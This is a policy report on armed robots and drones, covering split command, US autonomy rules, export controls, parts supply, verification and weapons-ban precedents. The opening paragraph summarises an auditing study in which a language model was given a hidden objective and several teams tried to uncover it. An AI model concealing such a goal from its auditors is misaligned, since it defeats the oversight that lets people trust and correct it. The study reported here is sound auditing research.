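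Auditors do better when they can examine a model's internal workings and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues, mainly at Anthropic, gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with that access succeeded, while the team that could only question the model failed.

This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the model was a chatbot and the teams knew there was something to find. An army that wanted similar audits would need the right to inspect a supplier's training data, and would have to check regularly that its robots were running the version of the software the auditors had approved. If the audit office reported only to the leader, its audits would catch disloyalty by the supplier but not by the leader.

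#### Split command

A government can also require more than one person to approve important actions. Separate officials could control the release of armed robots, their ammunition and their software updates, much as nuclear forces require two people for some tasks.

Adding approvers helps most when they are independent and willing to refuse. If two approvers from different institutions would each independently refuse an unlawful order half the time, both would approve it 25 percent of the time. With obedient commanders who each refuse one time in ten, the same protection would require about 13 approvals. If the president appoints both approvers and can dismiss them, the second may add almost no protection.

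Splitting command slows decisions. It therefore suits decisions that are rarely urgent, such as sending armed robots into the capital or changing whom they obey, but not decisions to fire at an incoming drone. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command would put more robots under one officer, although the Senate would have to confirm that officer, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

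### American rules

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, was written to guard against mistakes and malfunctions more than disloyal commanders. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that it was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the situation.

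A single general who used his judgment to order an attack by 10,000 robots could satisfy this standard. The directive also requires people to follow the law of war, but someone who gives an unlawful order is already ignoring the rules. The directive is only Pentagon policy, so the department can rewrite it without Congress. The White House's 90-day deadline for updating it passed in September, and it is unclear whether a new text exists.

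A law would be harder to change. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved rules on autonomous weapons and military AI as part of its version of the 2027 defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), they would write the existing review process into law and require systems to:

- allow human operators to supervise them
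- include ways to intervene or shut them down, and to switch to manual control
- give their controllers enough data to monitor them
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- comply with international law and the rules of engagement

The bill would also create a database of failures and near misses and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. The committee supports autonomous weapons in general and wants the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

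Keeping records would probably do more to prevent abuse than the other rules. An officer may hesitate if he knows that the robots record who ordered what and expects someone else to read the records. Records would do much less to deter a president who expects to control the investigators. Manual control lets a responsible officer stop a dangerous robot, but it might also let a disloyal officer override a robot that refuses to shoot.

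The bill assigns the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that these systems work in realistic conditions, but testing might suffer because the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill is also less specific about domestic surveillance than several other Democratic proposals. None of its reported provisions limits how many robots one person may command.

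The rules may not become law soon, because both chambers' versions of the defence bill expire if Congress doesn't agree on a final text by 3 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). But they could well return after that. The committee's text largely follows a bill by Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Their party won control of the Senate in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee.

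## Whether controls can slow the spread

A government can decide on its own who commands its robots, but it needs other suppliers to cooperate if it wants to keep robots from other countries and groups. Supporters of the four positions disagree about whether those suppliers will. Those who favor building in quantity argue that a country gains little by holding back if others will sell anyway. Denial and treaties look much more worthwhile if controls can delay the spread by ten years.

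Ground robots are too new to provide much evidence. The closest precedent is the large armed aerial drone, which exporting countries have tried to control for decades.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary 1987 agreement that now has 35 member states. It aims to limit the spread of missiles that can carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It has no inspectors or penalties, so each government applies its guidelines to its own exporters.

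The strictest guidelines apply to "Category I", which includes rockets and uncrewed aircraft with a range above 300 km and a payload above 500 kg. Members accept a "strong presumption to deny" these exports (Kuramitsu, 2025, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*), so a government should refuse unless it has an exceptional reason to agree. Governments decide case by case on exports of less capable systems, which fall into Category II. A drone has to pass both thresholds to count as Category I, so one that can carry at most 480 kg is excluded whatever its range.

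The missile agreement covers drones because most drones in the 1980s either flew one way, to test missiles, or made very short surveillance flights. Modern armed drones stay in the air for hours and return, like piloted aircraft. The agreement does not cover ground robots.

### How armed drones spread anyway

The United States sold very few armed drones. The Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones* reports that the country approved the sale of 103 large drones, but only Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom got armed versions. When American and Israeli export rules blocked sales to Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all three bought from China. "Countries that wanted armed drones only had one choice: China," the researcher Justin Bronk told Binder for *The Drone Dealer* (2021).

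China is not a member of the MTCR, and it says the drones it exports fall just below Category I. It also asks less of its customers than the United States does. A 2015 US policy required buyers of American drones to promise to obey international law and not to use the drones for unlawful force against their own people.

The political scientists Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann tracked which countries pursued and obtained armed drones from 1994 to 2019. They reported in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020) that only the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel had them before 2011, and that 18 more countries obtained them by the end of 2019. According to Majalla's reprint of the article, eleven of the 18 bought from China, and nine of those were not democracies. The United States exported armed drones only to France in those years. This doesn't match the Center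 for Public Integrity's list, but both lists are very short.

The statistical analysis in *Who's prone to drone* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022) supports the idea that Chinese supply made the difference. From 1994 to 2010, a country's type of government had no significant effect on whether it got armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies were more than eight times as likely as democracies to get them, according to their article. Countries that sought status were also more likely to pursue armed drones. The comparison between the two periods is somewhat weak, because only three countries had armed drones by the end of the first. But if demand alone had driven the spread, it would be odd for non-democracies to become more likely to get armed drones just when China began to sell them.

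China delivered 163 strike-capable drones from 2008 to 2018, according to CSIS's *Drone Transfers Data*, and had 13 customers for drones of all kinds. That averages about a dozen armed drones per customer, so the number of owners can rise quickly while the total stock stays low.

Turkey then overtook China as a seller of armed drones. It had wanted to buy American ones, and when the United States did not sell them, Turkish companies built their own. Turkey belongs to the MTCR, but its best-selling Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, so the presumption of denial does not apply. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones by China, Turkey and the United States to 40 countries since 2018. Turkey accounted for 65 percent of the sales, China for 26 percent and the United States for 8 percent (five or six sales). In 2022, six countries acquired military drones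 for the first time, and all six bought the TB2.

Export restraint probably helped slow the spread of armed drones. The United States first used one in combat in 2001, and ten years later only three countries had them. Part of that delay came from the difficulty of building such drones, but several countries bought them as soon as someone would sell. However, at least seven of the 18 new holders did not get their drones from China, so the drones would still have spread if China had refused to export them. Restraint failed because one capable supplier stayed outside the agreement and another found a large market for drones below the thresholds.

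### The American reinterpretation

The United States has twice loosened its interpretation of the MTCR. In July 2020 the first Trump administration decided to treat drones that fly slower than 800 km/h as Category II. On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews fighter aircraft exports, which face no presumption of denial. An official told Reuters that the aim was to make the United States the leading supplier instead of leaving the market to Turkey and China.

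According to Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports*, the 2020 change in US export policy opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers. That order would equal about 60 percent of all the armed drones China delivered from 2008 to 2018. It is unclear how many drones the United States has sold under the new policy, but CNAS found that it still rarely exported armed drones afterwards, so the change had little effect. Export rules were evidently not the only obstacle to American sales. Turkey offered quick delivery, and its drones had done well in three wars.

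CNAS (2017) had called for such a change eight years earlier, and CSIS's *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR* proposes going further, describing the targeted spread of American drones and missiles as "part of the solution". Such sales may give Washington influence over countries that would otherwise buy from China, but they do nothing to slow the spread, and they give other suppliers less reason to hold back. Washington still withholds drones when it fears they could be captured. Kuramitsu reports that it has not sold or given large drones to Ukraine, because Russia might get hold of the technology.

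### Which parts a government could control

Governments that cannot stop the sale of whole machines might still control the parts. In *Drones*, a study for the British think tank RUSI, Tollast (2025) examined the parts of small multi-rotor drones. Ground robots use many of the same parts. The table combines his findings with a rough judgement of how well a government could restrict access to each part. The rows on satellite links and precision joints go beyond his study.

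| Part | Supply | Could a government deny it? |
|---|---|---|
| Magnets for motors | China makes about 90 percent of the world's neodymium; other magnets can cost ten times as much | Yes, but mainly China |
| Lenses for good thermal cameras | Need germanium, which China dominates | Yes, but mainly China |
| Satellite links | Few networks, whose owners can cut off a terminal | Yes |
| Precision joints for humanoids | Few factories make them in quantity | Partly |
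| Control chips | Simple, widespread and hard to trace | Hardly |
| Target-recognition software | Runs on cheap boards and is easy to copy | Hardly |
| Frames, hand-built motors, open radio software | Anyone with a 3D printer and an internet connection can make or download them | No |

Western governments have little control over who gets the chips that drones use. Many drones use a processor designed by the European company STMicroelectronics. Russia has obtained it despite Western sanctions, and Ukraine's defence ministry found one in a Russian Molniya drone. The company now also has such chips made in China, where a competitor sells a comparable one. Even manufacturers often do not know where their chips come from. In an American government survey, 44 percent of companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

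The computers that make robots autonomous are hardly easier to control. The US government could stop sales of Nvidia's small AI boards, but some Russian drones already use the Orange Pi, a cheap Chinese board popular with hobbyists. Even the best trained models can leak when robots are captured, and simple models that recognise a vehicle are widely available anyway.

Controls work best on satellite links, because the company that runs the network can see each terminal and switch it off. In February 2026 SpaceX began to accept only registered Starlink terminals in Ukraine, and Russian units that had relied on smuggled ones lost their connections. Smugglers could not get around this by buying terminals elsewhere. But robots have other ways to stay in contact, so their owners can keep using them with less range and reliability.

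The number of parts a buyer needs matters as much as the type. A hobbyist can wind a good motor by hand, but Allan Evans, who runs the drone company Unusual Machines, told Tollast that the difficulty is making 10,000 identical ones. Shortages therefore hurt an army that needs millions of drones much more than a cartel that needs 50. Flight electronics that meet American rules on Chinese parts cost about $180 per drone, compared with $70 for a popular Chinese set. The extra $110 per drone would have added almost $500 million to Ukraine's planned purchase of 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025, but would add only $5,500 to an order of 50.

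Parts controls work best against large armies, which have the money and spies to get around them, and they barely affect the armed groups that are hardest to deter. This is a problem for supporters of denial, whose best argument concerns those groups.

### Ukraine and Russia as a test

Both sides in Ukraine depend on parts that China officially does not sell for war. *The Drone Supply Chain War* (Amoah, Bazilian and colleagues, 2025) reports that "nearly every unmanned system" on either side contains Chinese materials and components. The Chinese company DJI was not supposed to supply the war, yet in October 2023 Ukraine's prime minister claimed that his country was buying 60 percent of DJI's output.

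Chinese restrictions did make it harder for Ukraine to buy drones and parts. Tollast describes how a shipment of drones bound for Ukraine through a third country was intercepted in late 2022, and Russia then outbid Ukraine for them. Prices of some parts had tripled by early 2024. Ukrainian buyers also lost orders for fibre-optic cable to Russian bidders after the seller had accepted the Ukrainian offers.

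Despite the restrictions, Ukraine assembled around 600,000 first-person-view drones in 2023 and planned to buy more than seven times as many in 2025. Its buyers used resellers abroad, and its companies began making their own flight controllers and thermal cameras, though often with Chinese components.

Western controls on Russia had similar results. In April 2023 the US Treasury sanctioned Aeromotus, a company in the United Arab Emirates that resold DJI products to Russian importers. Some Russian units still had so many DJI drones that they could sacrifice the cheaper ones to find Ukrainian jammers. A Russian arms maker announced its own drone, which was probably a waterproofed Chinese racing drone and came with a control station that still had the Chinese brand name on it.

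China's controls affected who got the parts. In the first half of 2024, direct drone shipments from China were worth $14.5 million to Russia and about $200,000 to Ukraine. Most of the trade went through third countries, so the true gap may be much smaller. CSIS's *Why China’s UAV Supply Chain Restrictions Weaken Ukraine’s Negotiating Power* argues that China's control over parts gives it leverage over the fighting and the peace talks.

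The war shows that leaky controls only raise prices and delay deliveries. It does not show what strict controls would do, because China has never made a serious effort to cut off either side. If China stopped exporting magnets and checked every reseller, Ukraine could run short within months. China therefore has more power than any other country to slow the spread of military robots, and so far it has used that power selectively.

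### Do parts or organisation limit who can use robots well?

In *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued instead that governments worry too much about parts, because drone warfare spreads slowly even without controls. In their view, advanced drones need laboratories, test ranges and engineers whose experience other industries cannot easily supply, and an army that buys the drones still needs communications, analysts, maintenance crews and new ways of fighting. They found that even rich countries such as Germany and France had struggled to make or adopt advanced drones.

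Their claim about industry now looks weak for simple drones. Ukraine, one of Europe's poorest countries, makes millions of weapons that do much of what a loitering munition did in 2016, using parts meant for racing and farming. The claim looks stronger for large, complex drones. Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) found in *Droning On* that a country's technological capacity strongly predicts whether it gets the most sophisticated ones.

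Ukraine's experience supports their claim about organisation. Tollast reports that first-person-view drones typically hit their targets on about 30 percent of flights, and that poorly trained pilots do far worse. It takes more than ten drones to destroy a typical tank, and one heavily armoured tank took 60. Ukraine gets results despite these rates because it has operator schools, a digital record of strikes, a marketplace for units, and factories that get daily feedback from the front.

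Rich countries that are not at war have been slower to build up supplies of small drones. Britain's army received only 3,000 first-person-view drones in August 2025, and three leading American makers of small drones could together build about 48,000 a year. These countries are slower partly because they try to avoid Chinese parts, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay comes from scarce parts and how much from weak organisation.

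Russia has had better access to Chinese parts than Ukraine and has a much larger economy. If parts were the main limit, Russia should have more ground robots in use than Ukraine, but it appears to run far fewer missions with them. Poor communications are one likely reason, and communications are the kind of infrastructure Gilli and Gilli meant. Russia also has more soldiers to spare, so it may want robots less.

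Ukraine's experience shows that a country can make useful armed drones without an advanced industry, and it largely confirms that using many of them well takes years of organising. Governments can therefore also slow a rival by withholding training, repair teams and combat data, even when they cannot withhold motors. This would do little against an armed group, which can carry out a single attack without a supply corps.

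### Why inspectors cannot see autonomy

Any treaty needs a way to catch cheats, or each side will suspect the others and keep building. Inspectors can count missiles because missiles are large, few and slow to build. They can also tell similar ones apart. Under a 1987 treaty, the Soviet Union had to give up its SS-20 missiles but could keep the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors measured the neutrons coming from the warheads to check which missile was which (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Experts from both sides can repeat such physical measurements.

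Inspectors have no physical measurement for autonomy, since a software update may be enough to make a gun like the Droid's fire by itself. The owner could install the permitted software before an inspection and replace it the next day.

Random inspections detect banned parts more reliably than banned software. Suppose 5 percent of an army's robots carry a banned part. If inspectors examine 60 robots at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that carries it (1 − 0.95^60). If the 5 percent instead carry banned software, and the army can replace it overnight, before the inspection, the chance falls to almost nothing.

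Even counting the robots would be difficult. Ukraine may lose about 4,000 ground robots a month, so a declared total would be out of date before inspectors had checked it. Inspectors would have to monitor factories instead, and many of those are small workshops that also make civilian goods.

The experts who will work on an instrument in Geneva until 2028 can choose from several proposals, all with serious gaps:

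- **Shared software and records.** Fujimoto and Benz want states to agree on which model weights, code, training data and logs inspectors may see. A digital fingerprint could show that a robot runs the declared version without revealing the code. But it would not show what the software does in battle, and methods for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince both sides.
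- **Logs after an attack.** A sealed recorder could show whether a person approved a shot. It would help most with accidents that the owner wants to explain. A government that had lied about its robots could also refuse to hand over the recorder.
- **Common tests.** Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose shared standards for how reliably a weapon must recognise targets in new terrain, with each state testing its own weapons. States could accept this without giving away secrets. It would make weapons safer but would not catch a state that cheats on its own tests.
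- **Tracking computers and parts.** Fujimoto and Benz suggest monitoring the computing power that armies use for military AI. This may work for very large models. It would probably miss a program that recognises tanks, which needs little computing power to train and runs on a hobby board.

Even a government that checks its own weapons has trouble with updates. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the Pentagon's directive requires a new review for "substantial" changes but does not define the term. An international inspector would have the same difficulty and much less access.

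Inspectors could still look for physical signs of whether people choose the targets. An army with 10,000 armed robots and control posts for only 500 operators would have trouble explaining how people choose every target. Inspectors could also check whether a gun has a separate firing circuit that works only on a signal from the operator. A mechanic could bypass the circuit, but bypassing thousands of them would take time and leave evidence. Limits on hardware and on robots per operator are therefore easier to verify than a limit on what the software decides.

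### Earlier weapons bans

States have banned weapons before, with very different results.

| Ban | Who joined | Checks | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers (1995) | Includes the United States, Russia and China | No inspectors | No army is known to have used them widely |
| Chemical weapons (1993) | Nearly every state | Inspectors at military and industrial sites | Members destroyed all declared stocks by 2023; Syria used chemical weapons after joining |
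| Anti-personnel landmines (1997) | About 160 states, without the United States, Russia or China | Reports by members, no routine inspections | Members destroyed more than 55 million mines; five left in 2025 and 2026 |

The ban on blinding lasers has held without inspectors, most likely because armies lost little by accepting it. It covers only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, so soldiers can still use lasers to measure distance and guide bombs. Governments also agreed on it before armies relied on blinding lasers.

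Chemical weapons are more useful in war, but masks and suits can protect soldiers, and modern armies have better ways to kill. Inspectors can test for the banned chemicals and compare a factory's records with its stocks. The ban has worked least well against chlorine, which Syrian forces dropped on towns after Syria joined the treaty. Water plants and factories everywhere use chlorine, so no government could ban the substance itself. The hobby motors and cheap cameras used in military robots present the same problem.

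Biological weapons are a closer parallel to software. The 1972 ban on them still has no inspection system. Fujimoto and Benz blame the large number of companies and governments involved, the worldwide spread of research skills, and the civilian uses of nearly all the technology. They expect military AI to be harder still, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

Landmines are the most worrying precedent for robots because they are cheap, easy to make and useful to a weaker defender. The treaty banning them did a great deal of good while its members felt safe. After Russia, which never joined, invaded Ukraine, several of Russia's neighbours decided they might need mines. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. A state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine said in July 2025 that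 it was suspending the treaty instead. Whether the treaty allows this is disputed.

Across these cases, a weapon's military usefulness seems to matter more than inspection. States kept the laser ban, which has no inspections, because they hardly wanted the weapon, and five states left the mine ban when they wanted mines again. It also matters which countries join, since the five left because of a threat from a country the treaty did not bind. Inspection helps most when a government is tempted by a weapon but would give it up if it could be sure that others had.

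By these standards, a ban on cargo robots would fail at once, and hardly anyone proposes one. A ban on robots that choose human targets has better prospects for now because few armies have them. Its prospects will worsen if jamming makes remote control unreliable and armies start to depend on machines that need no signal. The states most likely to want such machines include those that have just left the mine treaty. Supporters of a ban therefore have good reason to hurry, although an early agreement without Russia might last only until its members next feel threatened.

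### What would settle the question

The best test would be a strict cut-off by a supplier committed to enforcing it. Suppose China stopped all sales of motors and magnets to Ukraine, including through resellers, while Russia could still buy them. If Ukraine's monthly count of robot missions halved once stocks ran out and was still down a year later, controls on parts could clearly slow even a determined army. If the count dipped but recovered within a few months despite higher prices, controls would do little more than make robots more expensive. Russia's losses of ground robots over the same months would help to show whether a change in the fighting had caused the drop.

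Controls aimed at armed groups could be tested by comparing two neighbouring countries where such groups are similarly active. Suppose only one began to register buyers of heavy drones and large cargo robots. If registration works, attacks should fall in that country without moving to the other. If groups instead bought their machines across the border, only a rule covering both countries could work.

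## Whether many holders or few are more dangerous

Slowing the spread of military robots is worthwhile only if more holders make the world more dangerous. Those who want to deny robots to new holders think they do, because each new holder can start a fight or pass its robots on. Those who want to share robots worry more that a few governments with robots could threaten many that have none. The number of holders may also matter less than how many robots each one has.

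All of these views assume that robots give their owners a real advantage. If they don't, it hardly matters who has them.

### What ground robots add to an army

RAND expects ground robots to matter most in supporting roles for the foreseeable future, even though a group of them has captured a Russian position. Its April 2026 commentary names two main obstacles to robot infantry: rough terrain and the vulnerable link to the operator. Software that could drive the robot would make the link less important, but so far most ground robots use autonomy only for narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. Crossing a battlefield is at least as complex as driving a robotaxi through London and takes a lot of computing. Doing that computing on board makes the robot more expensive, and doing it elsewhere requires the same vulnerable link.

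One Ukrainian officer cited by the Lowy Institute said that in some conditions robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five. If every failure meant losing a robot, the army would lose four robots per successful delivery, or about $44,000 at the average price brigades have paid.

Robots can make a large difference to supply. Kirichenko cites a November 2025 BBC report that robots carried up to 90 percent of supplies to front-line positions around Pokrovsk. An army that can feed soldiers where trucks cannot go can hold ground it would otherwise lose, but it still needs infantry to clear buildings and stay in them.

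Today's ground robots are therefore more useful for holding out against an attack than for conquering a neighbour. A government that owned half the world's ground robots would be much less threatening than one that owned half the world's bombers.

### Whether drones have changed who wins

Aerial drones provide more evidence, though it may not apply to ground robots. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested three common claims: that drones favour the attacker, help weak countries catch up with strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. After examining the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, they rejected all three claims.

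Nagorno-Karabakh was the hardest case for them, because many people credited drones with Azerbaijan's victory over Armenia in 2020. Azerbaijan turned old An-2 propeller planes into remotely piloted decoys. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to track the decoys, they gave away their positions, and Azerbaijan destroyed them. Its drones could then attack almost freely. Later in the war, Armenia fielded better jammers and air defences, and the drones lost much of their advantage.

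The drones also helped the side that was already stronger. Azerbaijan spent $2.2 billion on defence in 2020, against Armenia's $638 million, and Turkey gave it equipment, troops and advice. The decisive battle, for the city of Shusha, was fought in the streets. About 400 Azerbaijani special forces marched for five days through forests and ravines to reach the city, and fog kept the drones away.

The war in Ukraine supports Calcara and colleagues on the first claim. Drones there have mostly stopped attackers, partly because constant surveillance makes surprise difficult, as Schwartz, Chin and Bartos explain in *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (2025). *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) finds only that current evidence "may tilt toward defense".

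The finding that drones do not help the weak looks less secure. Ukraine has held off a much larger army partly with drones, and rebels in Myanmar have built drones with 3D printers and parts from Chinese commercial models to fight an army that has Russian jets. Calcara and colleagues studied only large drones that fly for many hours, such as the Bayraktar TB2, and warned that their conclusions might not hold for later generations. Large drones need trained crews and protection from air defences, but a rebel group can lose a small one every day and keep fighting.

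Close combat continues, but it has become less important. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* reports that drones caused 70 percent of battlefield injuries or deaths in Ukraine in 2024, overtaking artillery. Pettyjohn (2024) argued in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion* that drones had not changed the basic character of war and would not decide who won. She wrote in March 2024, before much of that year's fighting, but no breakthrough since has proved her wrong about the outcome.

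If drones mainly help defenders, fewer countries should be easy to conquer as more of them acquire drones. But a war between two well-defended countries can last for years. Whether the spread of drones is worth that risk depends on how often they deter attacks.

### Losing a machine instead of a crew

A government risks fewer of its own people when it sends a machine, so it may be quicker to use force. Al Majalla's *Drones Are Destabilizing Global Politics* argues that cheap drones make conflict between states tempting. But Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann, in a paper that Disanto (2016) summarises, expected drones to have little effect on wars between countries because of the drones' technical limits. They thought drones might even calm disputed borders by letting each side see what the other was doing.

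In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg examined what happens after an enemy shoots down a drone. He divided 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis. A fictional country, Katunia, had shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft flying over a US ally. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and three read that it was a crewed plane whose four crew members had died. The scenarios were otherwise identical.

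None of the four drone teams recommended a military strike. They proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts or a show of force, and some joked about the loss. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one officer said. All three crewed-aircraft teams recommended strikes on Katunia, and two also wanted to send forces across the border to recover the bodies.

Seven teams is a small sample, but the result is unlikely to be luck. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three with a crewed plane. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. On average, they chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone than when it was crewed, even if rescuers had saved the pilot.

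Real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia did not visibly retaliate. A month later Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran shot down an American drone that cost $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack.

Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to weaken this restraint and provoke stronger responses, especially from a country with few drones. In another wargame, he found that leaders may shoot at drones more readily because they expect little retaliation. Drones could therefore cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous. If they cut the chance that an incident escalates from 10 percent to 2 percent, for example, escalation would become rarer overall only if there were fewer than five times as many incidents.

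A more serious limit is that the games covered the loss of an unarmed machine. The results probably apply to a ground robot that the enemy destroys while it is patrolling or carrying supplies, but they are much weaker evidence about robots that shoot. If an armed robot crosses a border and kills ten soldiers, the victims' government has little reason to care that nobody was inside it.

### What the statistics show

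*Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, or Are They Counterproductive?*, the largest statistical study of drones and violence, examined how armed drones affected terrorism in the eighteen countries that had them. According to the authors' summary for the MIT Center for International Studies, getting armed drones led to about six fewer attacks and 31 fewer deaths from terrorism a year. Earlier research had concentrated on Pakistan, where Patrick Johnston and Anoop Sarbahi found in a 2016 article that American drone strikes were associated with fewer and less deadly militant attacks.

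These are reductions of 35 and 75 percent, which implies that a typical country would otherwise have suffered about 17 attacks and 41 deaths. The authors are more confident that drones reduce terrorism than they are about the size of the effect, which varies with the statistical model.

This is a point in favour of more holders, at least when they are governments. But the study counts only people killed by terrorists, not by drones. A government whose drones killed 40 villagers while terrorists killed 31 fewer people would count as a success by this measure. The study also gives no reason to expect good results when terrorists have drones.

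Statistics on drones in civil wars are harder to interpret. The Modern War Institute notes that Sudan and the Sahel accounted for 84 percent of Africa's drone strikes in 2024, and that the fighting in both continued. Governments use the most drones where they face the worst wars, so this does not show that drones made the wars worse, but it gives little reason to hope that drones will end them. allAfrica's *Africa's Drone Wars Are Growing* cites the researcher Brendon Cannon, who found that drones bring African governments tactical gains but rarely victory.

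The statistical evidence on wars between states is even thinner, partly because such wars are rare. If a country buys drones and fights its neighbour two years later, it may have bought them because it already expected the war.

### Civil wars and outside suppliers

Schwartz, Chin and Bartos cite data showing that the number of states using drones rose from 16 in 2018 to 40 in 2023. Over the same period, the number of armed groups that launched drone attacks rose from 6 to 91.

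Schwartz and colleagues argue that this makes civil wars worse in three ways. Cheap drones make rebellion look more feasible to groups that could never afford aircraft. They let foreign governments take part without risking their own soldiers. They also make it harder for either side to advance, so a war that the government might have won quickly becomes a stalemate. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that drones can also help a government detect a rebellion early. They support their argument with examples, not a statistical test.

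One example is the M23 rebel movement in eastern Congo. Its uprising failed in 2012 and 2013, when it had no air support. In a later offensive, it captured Goma and Bukavu in early 2025 with help from Rwandan drones. However, UN experts have also reported thousands of Rwandan soldiers fighting alongside M23, so the drones may not have been the main reason for its success.

#### Sudan

Sudan is the clearest case of a war that outside suppliers have filled with drones. The army has been fighting the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, since April 2023. At first only the army had aircraft. It has since received drone technology from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, while the RSF gets its drone technology through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). The Emirates deny arming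 the RSF.

Drones killed at least 2,670 people in Sudan in 2025, including fighters, according to figures from the conflict monitor ACLED cited by The Independent. Deaths rose 600 percent from 2024 while the number of drone attacks rose 81 percent, so the average attack killed almost four times as many people.

The UN Human Rights Office confirmed that at least 2,230 civilians died in the conflict between January and October 2026, and that drones killed more than 1,630 of them, or about 73 percent, according to allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026). The true totals are probably much higher, since the office includes only cases it can verify. In the first half of the year, it documented 39 drone strikes on markets and 16 attacks on healthcare facilities.

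In May the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned that drones would let the fighting continue through the rainy season, when it used to ease, allAfrica reported. Later figures partly support his warning. Drones killed about 220 civilians a month from January to April and about 130 a month from July to October. But civilian deaths from all weapons fell only slightly, from about 232 a month in the first half of the year to 210 a month from July to October.

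The war in Sudan seems to support those who want fewer holders. The RSF could not have competed with the army's air force without drones, and Schwartz and colleagues think the drones have probably made the war last longer. But nobody knows what would have happened if the army had been the only side with air power. It might have won sooner, or it might have bombed civilians for years without fear of retaliation.

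#### Ethiopia

In Ethiopia, cheap drones strengthened the government, and civilians still died in large numbers. Ethiopian drone attacks caused nearly half of the 943 drone-related deaths that the campaign group Drone Wars UK recorded in six African countries, according to ADF Magazine's *African Militaries' Growing Drone Use Takes a Heavy Toll on Civilians* (2025). One analyst it quotes thinks drones can make governments more confident of winning and "less willing to come to the negotiating table".

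Drones have killed many civilians both in wars where two sides had them and in wars where the government had a large advantage. How many sides in a war have drones may matter less than whether they are willing to strike a market and whether their suppliers keep sending drones afterward.

These wars are a poor guide to ground robots, which cannot strike towns far behind the front. If an outside power supplied cargo robots, it would be more likely to prolong a war by helping soldiers stay in their trenches than by killing people in distant markets.

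### Waltz and Sagan on nuclear weapons

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether war becomes more or less likely when more holders have a dangerous weapon. The best-known exchange is between Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, over the spread of nuclear weapons.

Waltz argued in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981) that a slow spread would probably make the world safer. With conventional weapons, a leader can hope to win quickly with bearable losses, and many wars begin because a leader misjudges this. With nuclear weapons, any leader can see that attacking could mean losing whole cities. Even a small country can deter a large one, because only a few of its bombs need to survive a first strike. Waltz expected new nuclear states to be as careful as the old ones because they would face the same danger.

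In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: A Debate* (1995), which he wrote with Waltz, Sagan replied that military organisations control the weapons and do not always act in their country's interest. Some officers favour attacking a rival before it can build its own bomb, as some American officers did in the early 1950s. Armies may also leave their weapons exposed to a first strike, which tempts a rival to fire first in a crisis.

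His other main concern was accidents. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American radar operators mistakenly reported a missile flying from Cuba towards Florida because someone had loaded a training tape that simulated an attack. Every new nuclear state adds another organisation that can make such a mistake, possibly with less money for safeguards.

Later events did not settle the argument. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought each other in Kargil a year later. Waltz stressed that the war stayed small, while Sagan thought it had started partly because Pakistani officers believed their new weapons would protect them from a full-scale Indian response.

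### Which of their premises fit robots

Waltz's optimism depends on weapons being too terrible to use. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, while armies use drones and ground robots every day. A government can lose 5,000 robots, replace them and keep fighting. Leaders who have robots can still hope for an easy victory, and Waltz thought this hope was what made conventional weapons dangerous.

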